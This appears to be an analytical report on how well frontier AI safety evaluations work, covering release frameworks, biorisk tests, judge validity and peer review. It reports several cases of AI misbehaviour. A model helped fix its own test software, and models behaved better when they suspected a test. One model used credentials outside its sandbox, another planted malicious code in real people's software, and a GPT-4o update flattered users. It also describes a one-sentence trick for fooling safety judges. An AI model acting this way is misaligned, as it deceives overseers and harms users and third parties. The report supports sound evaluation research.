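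Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a version of a cybersecurity benchmark that used serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, said testers get little time and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily.

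Some outsiders have recently had much longer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its people would work inside OpenAI for four months and examine models during training, testing and internal use. Apollo was one of four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's access. The limits may leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users, however many months it has.

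### A model that helped repair its own tests

Developers can also save time by having a model do some of the testing. Anthropic discloses in the Opus 4.6 card that its staff, working "under time pressure", used the model extensively to debug "its own evaluation infrastructure", analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the tests meant to expose it.

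Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it thought models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have coherent, dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular, since much of the evidence about a model's goals comes from tests, and Opus 4.6 had worked on the testing software. If the model had tampered with that software to hide its goals, Anthropic might still have found nothing. But the company also had other evidence, including reports from outside testers, studies of the model's internal workings and observations of its behavior in everyday use at Anthropic.

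Honest mistakes are probably more common than sabotage. Suppose a quarter of the attempts in a hacking test crash, and the model succeeds in 60% of the rest. An engineer asks the model to fix the software, and the model changes it to count each crash as a failed attempt. The test now runs to the end and gives a believable score of 45%. With a day until launch, the engineer may not check the fix closely. Anthropic warns that teams in this position "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

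The team could catch this mistake by running an older model through the software before and after the fix. If the older model's score also drops, the fix has changed the measurement. This check takes computing time but little human work. It would not expose a model that tampered only with its own results, so someone independent would still have to read the changes.

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence about schedules than most of the testimony, because it comes from the developer and concerns a specific model. It shows that time pressure affected how the company ran its tests, but not that any score in the system card was wrong.

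### Faster tests and postponed releases

OpenAI's point about automation is fair. With enough computers, a developer can run 5,000 fixed prompts through a model and have a judge score the answers in an afternoon, and the result is no worse than if the job had taken a month. Fast tests are also easy to repeat when the model changes late. Five days of testing in 2026 may cover more than months of testing did in 2023, so the number of days is a poor measure of thoroughness.

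Automation helps less with work that people have to do. Experts still need time to look for weaknesses in an unfamiliar model, and trials in which volunteers attempt a task with the model's help can't run much faster than the volunteers work. Checking a judge against human labels also takes people's time, so a developer can run more tests than ever in the last week before release and still not know how often its judge is wrong.

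Developers sometimes delay a launch for safety reasons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. The uncertain result led to more caution, although the schedule gave the company a reason to treat the result as good enough.

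In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay dated November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that AI companies should slow down without stopping, and describes three delays. One was a pause on general releases of new frontier models until Anthropic could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

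Anthropic assessed safety classifiers before relying on them for more capable models, found them inadequate and accepted a commercial cost. This case is strong evidence that launch dates do not always take priority. To judge whether the assessment was sound, outsiders would need the classifiers' error rates and the standard they failed to meet.

Amodei writes, in a passage that Johnson also quotes, that Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. This gave testers more time before full internal deployment.

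In the third delay, Anthropic postponed the first and longest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the main purposes are to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. One commenter there wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished the first stage for another model and would spend the time on that model's later stages anyway.

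The delay was a significant competitive setback by the industry's standards. Amodei notes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (also reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), though one morning's trading is weak evidence about commercial pressure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues.

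The staff changes may matter more for validation than the six-week delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic could assign some of them to check measurements. The delay comes before training, but testing is rushed at the end. Testers get no extra time with the finished model if the launch also moves back six weeks, and they may get less if the launch date stays the same.

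## How a test result becomes a release decision

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework, a written policy that links test results to safeguards and release decisions. A framework usually names several capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company has to add stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. If a new model tests below every threshold, the company can release it with ordinary safeguards.

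### What a pass is worth

A pass is stronger evidence of safety when the test is more likely to catch a dangerous model. Suppose experts estimate, before any testing, a 20% chance that a new model is over the threshold. The test has a specificity of 95%, meaning it passes 95 of every 100 safe models. The table shows the results for 1,000 such models, 200 of them dangerous, under a good test and a weaker one.

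| | Test catches 95% of dangerous models | Test catches 60% of dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 10 | 80 |
| Safe models that pass | 760 | 760 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 10 ÷ 770 = 1.3% | 80 ÷ 840 = 9.5% |

A pass looks the same to the company whether the test catches 95% of dangerous models or 60%. If the company believes the figure is 95% when it is 60%, the remaining risk is seven times what it thinks.

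The risk that remains after a pass also depends on the starting chance. If experts had put that chance at 50%, a pass would have left a risk of 5% with the good test and 30% with the weaker one. A test that was good enough for last year's model may therefore be too weak for a more capable one, even if the test's error rates have not changed.

Companies usually run several tests, which helps only if the tests fail for different reasons. If two independent tests each catch 60% of dangerous models, a model that passes both has about a 4% chance of being dangerous. If the two tests always make the same mistakes, perhaps because one team gave up too early on drawing out the model's abilities, the chance stays at 9.5%, the same as after passing one test.

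Nobody knows the recall of a real dangerous-capability test. People can check a judge by labelling answers, but no one has a stock of models that are known to have helped someone build a weapon. A developer has to argue for its test indirectly, and the argument needs:

- a threshold that the company fixed before it saw the score
- full elicitation, which means that testers drew out the most the model can do
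- evidence that the score is linked to real danger

### Thresholds and elicitation

Without a threshold set in advance, a company can decide that whatever the model scored is still acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, finds that their published frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and a clear decision-maker. According to the index, xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, and OpenAI's leadership can override its own Safety Advisory Group.

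Written thresholds can still be ambiguous. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares how companies define dangerous help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's definition refers to helping novices, while Amazon's refers to helping people who are not subject-matter experts. If a model could guide a biology graduate who has never handled a virus, but not a complete beginner, it might exceed Amazon's threshold but not OpenAI's.

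Companies also choose what to compare a model with. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises most frameworks for comparing new models with existing AI instead of with what people can do without AI. Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time without AI, and each new model adds four percentage points. No single increase looks alarming, but after six releases the rate is 34%. Comparing with existing AI makes some sense, since withholding a model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but it lets companies approve each release without considering the total increase.

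*Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the framework Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can include evidence that no single score captures, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to work out what would have changed the decision.

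It is sometimes unclear whether a safety argument played any part in a release decision. Google DeepMind wrote a detailed case that its models were not capable of scheming (secretly working against the people who oversee them) and cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case in its release decision or had meant it as research.

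Weak elicitation can turn a test that should catch 95% of dangerous models into one that catches 60%, because a dangerous model that underperforms gets a safe-looking score. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task, but got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score with several attempts. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 from its predecessor. METR had already got 0.51 from the predecessor on the same part. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but the difference between the two teams' scores was still far larger than the difference Anthropic found between the two models.

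### What biology tests can rule out

The link between test score and danger is hardest to show in biology, where nobody can run the real experiment. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined what eight AI companies had published about their tests for biological risk. Four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

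Some of these questions are closer to laboratory work than others. ProtocolQA puts artificial errors into public laboratory protocols and asks the model to find them, but an attacker could look up the correct version. The questions in WMDP, another common set, often resemble a science quiz. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative, because it asks about practical problems whose answers are not on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

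A low score on such tests is good evidence of safety, since a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to guide anyone through the work. A high score doesn't establish danger, because even if the model knows the theory, its user may lack a suitable laboratory or the manual skill that comes only from practice. By mid-2025, models had come close to the maximum on most public biology tests, so those tests could no longer rule out danger.

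Companies also run uplift trials, in which some volunteers attempt part of a dangerous project with the model's help and others have only the internet. These trials come closer to answering the question, but outsiders often can't interpret the results. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set one threshold for significant additional risk at five times the internet-only group's score. That group scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. This makes sense only if scores can go above 100%, and Anthropic did not publish the scale.

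Ho and Berg conclude that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards to Opus 4, because nobody could rule out the danger. Their conclusion depends on requiring developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it without such safeguards. Inconclusive tests don't show that, so they are a good reason to take precautions.

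### Reports without a stated trigger

In June 2025, a critic who tracks AI companies' safety claims argued that reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support the claim that their models lacked dangerous abilities. One example was OpenAI's system card for its model o3. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. On one of the four knowledge and troubleshooting tests it reported, o3 approached the maximum score, and on the other three it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its threshold, without explaining why or what result would have changed that conclusion.

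Some readers defended the companies. One argued that current tests don't require a model to keep track of a long project, so a model could beat experts on them and still be of little use to an attacker. Companies could therefore reasonably demand very high scores before calling a model dangerous, on this reader's view. But the same reader could not see why, in that case, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and the smaller Sonnet 4 as safe. The defence may well be right, but the critic's complaint was that the companies had not made this argument in their reports.

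In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from that spring more systematically. They compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote about each chemical and biological benchmark with STREAM, a reporting checklist they had helped write. The best-documented test met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3 and 11 of 23 for Opus 4. No test of Gemini 2.5 Pro met more than five.

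Seven of the criteria were not met by any of the three reports. No company gave an example question or full details of its elicitation, and none stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how they combined into a verdict.

Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and found it somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, though the experts had answered a harder version of one test. OpenAI's system card reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a reader would have thought o3 was no better at virology. OpenAI had used an easier format, in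 which the model picks one correct answer from a list. When the test's makers used the format they recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Three people's judgement of three reports can't describe the whole industry, and the companies were among the most open at the time. Reed and colleagues also accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh its evidence as a whole. They ask only that the company publish in advance an example of results that would worry it, and it could revise that example later.

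Anthropic has since become more open about its doubts. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. A version without safeguards also scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its ceiling and the people being manipulated were simulated. Both objections are fair, but a lower score would also have come from simulated people, and it might have counted as a pass.

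In November 2026, Anthropic still had not stated what test result would cross its threshold for new weapons. In a biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, expert graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic classified the model as below that threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic does not say what higher number would have crossed the threshold, so a reader can't tell whether 30 working days or a feasibility score of 5 would have been enough.

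### When safeguards carry the argument

The companies soon changed the claim. By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, and that safeguards would prevent misuse. Filters would block dangerous answers, and security measures would stop outsiders from stealing the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products are the same model, and that Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone.

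A weak capability test does less damage under this approach because the company assumes the model has the dangerous capability instead of trying to rule it out. The release decision then depends on measurements of the safeguards, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request. Those measurements also need validation, and many come from automatic judges whose errors can hide harm. In 2025 xAI reported that one of its models answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even under a jailbreak. Yet the model did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. xAI may have kept its safeguards narrow on purpose, but if so, the 1% covers far fewer dangers than a reader would assume.

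Companies can also vary who gets access. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes estimating the harm expected from each way of releasing a model, starting with the harm that would occur without AI and adding what the model contributes. In its illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, as of June 2026, only internal use of the most advanced models clearly fell below the proposed limit. Public access did not clearly fall below it, even with strong safeguards. Access for vetted customers might meet the limit if independent audits showed that identity checks, monitoring and refusals worked well enough. The estimates rest on assumed scenarios, so the exact results are weak evidence, but the calculation shows that the decision depends on how far the safeguards reduce exposure in practice, which has not been measured.

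### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how it had come to be released.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who try each new model before launch said this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. Researchers at the company had discussed that risk for a while, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it, so nobody had a number to set against the favourable ones. OpenAI launched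 the update because of the positive signals from users, which it now calls the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by how often people click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update had added the same kind of click to the signals used in training. The trial therefore tested the model partly on the user approval it had been trained to win. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, so approval was the wrong construct for detecting this fault, even though the trial may have measured approval quite accurately.

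OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when its only evidence is proxy measurements or testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

OpenAI's account of its own decision is direct evidence that good numbers can outweigh a correct warning. But it is a single case, and it became known because the release went wrong. Testers may often wrongly judge a new model to be slightly off, and a company that stopped for every such doubt would hold back many good updates. The account doesn't mention a deadline, so it provides little evidence about time pressure.

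A vague doubt can often become a quick test. The staff could have written 100 messages in which a user describes a bad plan, then compared the old model's answers with the new one's. At three minutes a pair, this would have taken one person five hours.

### Models that recognise a test

A developer also needs to know whether a model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which the model worked. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent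 Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested a version of the model before its release. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, only about 20 of 500 runs would be free of this suspicion and could be compared with the rest. Twenty runs are too few to say much about rare behaviour, and they might also differ from the rest in other ways.

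A model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the thought, and Anthropic's own audit tried to separate the two. As cheema explains, an AI investigator examined the model's internal states, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how strongly those states linked the thought to something the model did. The 43% mentioned earlier for Mythos 5.2 is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. The score doesn't measure the direction of the effect. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take more risks because it thinks no real person can get hurt.

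Testers can measure the direction by changing what they tell the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

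An effect of that size would undermine a release test. If a model cheats in 34% of runs, the chance of seeing no cheating in ten runs is under 2%. If the same model detects that it is being tested and cheats in only 7%, that chance rises to 48%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. On a broader set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, so part of its better record may come from detecting traps.

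XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation. This matters for the low rating because only an improvement from training would carry over to ordinary use. Mowshowitz still tentatively agrees with the rating.

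When a model suspects it is being tested, bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A developer should worry about a failed test of this kind whatever the model believed, but should give a pass less weight the more the model suspected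 it was being tested.

### What the laws require

Anthropic has written a single compliance framework that covers two sets of rules with different requirements, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the code of practice under the EU AI Act.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act does not specify what makes an evaluation valid, but the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, calls for internal validity (the result is not an accident of the set-up), external validity and reproducibility. It also calls for elicitation that matches what a likely misuser could achieve.

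These provisions come close to requiring evidence of validity, but they do not set a maximum error rate. Developers also send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, not to the public, so outsiders may learn no more than before about how often a company's tests miss danger.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a test misses 40% of dangerous models, a developer that honestly reports a pass would probably still comply, as long as it does not claim more for the test than it has reason to believe.

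New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's approach and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both state laws call for methods and results, but only the EU code explicitly calls for validity.

### When an imperfect number is better than none

Even the weaker test in the invented example is informative. A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 9.5%, and a fail raises it to 75%, because the test flags 120 dangerous models and only 40 safe ones. A company that discarded the test would know less about the models it releases.

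Whether the number improves the decision depends on what the company would do without it. Suppose the company adds strong safeguards whenever it estimates the risk that a model is dangerous at above 5%. With no test, it estimates the risk at 20% and protects all 1,000 models. With the weaker test and an accurate estimate of its recall, it estimates the risk after a pass at 9.5% and again protects them all. But if it believes that the test catches 95% of dangerous models, it estimates the risk after a pass at 1.3%. It then releases 840 models with ordinary safeguards, 80 of them dangerous, which is a worse outcome than if it had no number.

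By contrast, if a company would otherwise release every model with ordinary safeguards, the same test stops 120 of the 200 dangerous models, even if the company badly overestimates how well the test works.

Companies differ in whether they release a model by default. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out danger, and OpenAI slowed the release of Astra for a similar reason. But the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to their limits. As release becomes the default, even a weak test adds some protection, as long as a bad result still leads someone to act.

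Other evidence can also make a release decision less dependent on the test result. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that policymakers not treat capability thresholds as complete assurance, and that they supplement them with evidence about behaviour, governance and auditability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release remain necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It proposes relying more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and renewing permission at intervals. Monitoring real use avoids some of the artificiality of a test, but it finds a problem only after some users have encountered it.

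A developer that can't measure its test's recall can still publish the recall the test would need. If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing, the test's specificity is 95%, and the developer accepts at most a 5% chance of danger after a pass, the test must catch at least 80% of dangerous models for a pass to justify ordinary safeguards. Outside experts could then debate whether 80% is plausible, which is much easier to answer than whether the model is safe.

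## What peer review and reporting rules can catch

Whether peer review can catch a kind of error depends on the work needed to expose it. For example, a reviewer can see that a paper gives no error rates for its judge, but can't tell what those rates would have been.

### Four ways to expose an error

| What the checker does | Errors it can expose | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the paper | No human labels, no margins of error, a claim wider than the test | The paper |
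| Recomputes the printed figures | Swapped rows, percentages that don't fit the counts | The paper and a calculator |
| Inspects or reruns the code | Graders that reject correct answers, trials missing from an average | Code and data, often access to the model |
| Labels the answers again | A judge that flags harmless answers or misses harmful ones | The model's answers and people's time |

Ordinary review is mostly reading. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the reviewers' job at NeurIPS as reading and evaluating a set of papers and joining the discussion of each. Reviewers may also recompute a figure or try the code, but they don't have to. They can relabel answers only if the authors supply them.

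Rerunning code does not always expose an error, and no number of reruns would have exposed the fault in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. Reading the code can reveal more. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a study of benchmarks in which a model operates software. Some graders gave credit when the model clicked "Save" and did not confirm that the underlying data had changed, which the scores alone would not have shown.

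### A table that doesn't fit its own formula

Yu and colleagues, whose paper is about how to measure safety, made an error that a reader can find with a calculator. They convert a model's refusal rates into an estimate of how often users would get harmful content:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

Their table applies this to Claude 3 Haiku. Here are its figures per 10,000 queries, next to what the formula gives:

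| Category | Refusal rate | Queries in the category | Exposure by the formula | Exposure as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 14 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 79 | 15 | 115 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 593 | 90 | 12 |

The violence row is impossible even without the formula, since 79 requests can't produce 115 harmful answers. Recomputing shows that something is wrong but doesn't give the right values. The correct refusal rates are in the paper's appendix, which lists them the other way round, 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content. With these rates, the formula gives 12 for violence and 115 for sexual content. The refusal rates and the results had both been swapped between the two rows, while the numbers of queries were in the correct rows.

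The latest available version of the preprint still has the error, and its main text repeats the wrong figure for violence. The general point still holds, because exposure does differ greatly even where refusal rates are similar. But a developer who relied on the table would focus on the wrong category.

Slips like this are easy to make. Beygelzimer and colleagues give the size of an earlier experiment as 166 papers in one place and 116 in another. The correct number is 166, because they report the 43 disagreements as 25.9% of the papers, and 43 would be 37% of 116.

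### How much reviewers notice

That earlier experiment was the first of two that NeurIPS ran to test whether separate groups of reviewers would reach the same decision. For the second, in 2021, the organisers picked 10% of submissions at random, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each and split the reviewers into two committees. The committees did not know the papers had been duplicated.

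| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two sets of reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same share if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

If NeurIPS had repeated its review process, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. In 2021, discussion did little to increase agreement between the two committees that reviewed the same papers. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before the authors replied and 0.586 at the end.

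These figures concern decisions, however, and committees can disagree about how interesting a paper is without either having missed an error. In 2021 the organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. They rejected only four of the 203 papers with split decisions for such a flaw, including one that a committee had recommended for special attention. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Most splits were therefore probably about merit, though the experiment could not count flaws that both committees missed.

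*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis, comes closer to measuring what reviewers notice. It takes the 298 papers from the 2021 experiment whose reviews from both committees are public, and uses a language model to split each review into separate claims. Only a third of one committee's claims also came up in the other committee. The paper estimates that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that further reviewers from the same pool would eventually raise, so three independent reviewers would raise at most 18% between them.

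Reviewers also raised problems that did not exist. The paper under review clearly refuted 18.2% of their concrete criticisms. A language model assessed this from the published versions, and some authors may have fixed the faults before publication, so the true share could be lower. The analysis also covers issues of every kind, many minor, and reviewers are more likely to raise a glaring omission than an average issue. Still, authors can't assume that three reviewers will ask about the judge.

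The 2021 committees agreed even less about which papers needed ethics review. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

Journals have similar trouble. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts an experiment from around 1980 in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the journals that had printed them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed that the papers had already been published. Of the nine papers that were reviewed again, eight were rejected, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". Either the original reviewers had missed these flaws or the new reviewers were wrong to report them.

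For ICLR, researchers have had to work from published scores instead of duplicate reviews. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an estimate that an accepted paper's chance of being accepted again fell from 75% in 2017 to 66% in 2020. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates pairs of ICLR committees and finds about the same rate of disagreement as NeurIPS did in 2021. Both results depend on a model of how committees decide, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments.

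### What the reporting standards require

Reporting standards specify what authors should include in a paper, so that a check depends less on whether a particular reviewer thinks of it. Bean and colleagues followed their review of benchmarks with eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. The last column below is an assessment of what an outsider would need to verify that the authors had done the work.

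| Recommendation | What authors have to do, for example | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what the definition leaves out and measure its parts separately | The paper |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Check that software which extracts answers does so accurately | Answers and new labels |
| Build a representative set of tasks | Sample tasks deliberately and verify each one | The tasks and an expert |
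| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Compare scores on the old and new versions | The paper |
| Prepare for leaked answers | Test for leaks and keep some tasks private | Access to models |
| Compare models statistically | Justify the sample size and give margins of error | The paper and the scores |
| Analyse errors | Find out whether models fail for unrelated reasons | The models' answers |
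| Justify construct validity | Explain how the task and metric follow from the definition | The paper |

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They judge it generally valid for what it tests but find gaps. Its makers did not analyse the errors, and they gave their own model a calculator but did not include one in the benchmark, so other teams' scores may partly reflect a different set-up. Models later did much worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original answers had leaked into their training data. The makers could have prepared for leaks by keeping some questions private, but reviewers of the original paper could not have detected a leak that happened later.

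*LLJ Cards*, the guide by Chehbouni and colleagues, has 45 questions about models used as judges. Its five cards cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge itself. Some questions address the risk that authors will try several judges and keep the result they like best. Authors have to list the models and prompts they tried, report how each did, and explain when they stopped adjusting. They also have to record which version of a model they used and on what date, which would have helped researchers who compared Perspective scores from different years.

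Most of these questions require only disclosure, so a paper can meet the standard even if the team answers truthfully that it did not test its judge for validity. The disclosure is still useful because readers then know to discount the number.

Gao requires authors to publish a corrected attack success rate, along with their judge's precision and recall on a human-labelled sample of the data they report on.

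Gao also recommends that authors try to fool their own judge. Gao tested this on harmful answers that three small chat models had correctly flagged, adding one sentence of polite refusal before each answer and leaving the rest unchanged. Depending on the model, 39% to 88% of the verdicts switched to harmless. The added sentence almost never changed the HarmBench classifier's verdicts, but an attack computed from the classifier's published weights changed 21 of 30. Two people then checked 80 of the altered answers and, after settling five disagreements, found all 80 still harmful. In two of those disagreements, the refusal sentence had also misled one of the two people, which is a good reason to have two people label each answer.

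STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues used to compare company reports, has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Under these criteria, developers state whether they compared an automatic grader with human graders, which safeguards were active, and what result would have changed their conclusion. They also state how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment and whether anyone notable disagreed. These last two items would document some of the schedule pressure that outsiders now learn about mainly from leaks. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, a developer can have a third party attest to it.

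STREAM doesn't cover trials with human volunteers or open-ended attempts to break a model. It also only governs how developers describe a test, not how good the test has to be.

### Box-ticking

The usual objection to checklists is that authors tick every box and change nothing. Comparing NeurIPS reviews from 2014 and 2021 can't settle whether that is true. NeurIPS introduced an author checklist in 2021 and asked reviewers to use it as a reference, and its committees disagreed about as often that year as in 2014. But the conference had grown more than fivefold, the 2014 sample was small, and a checklist could improve papers without making reviewers agree.

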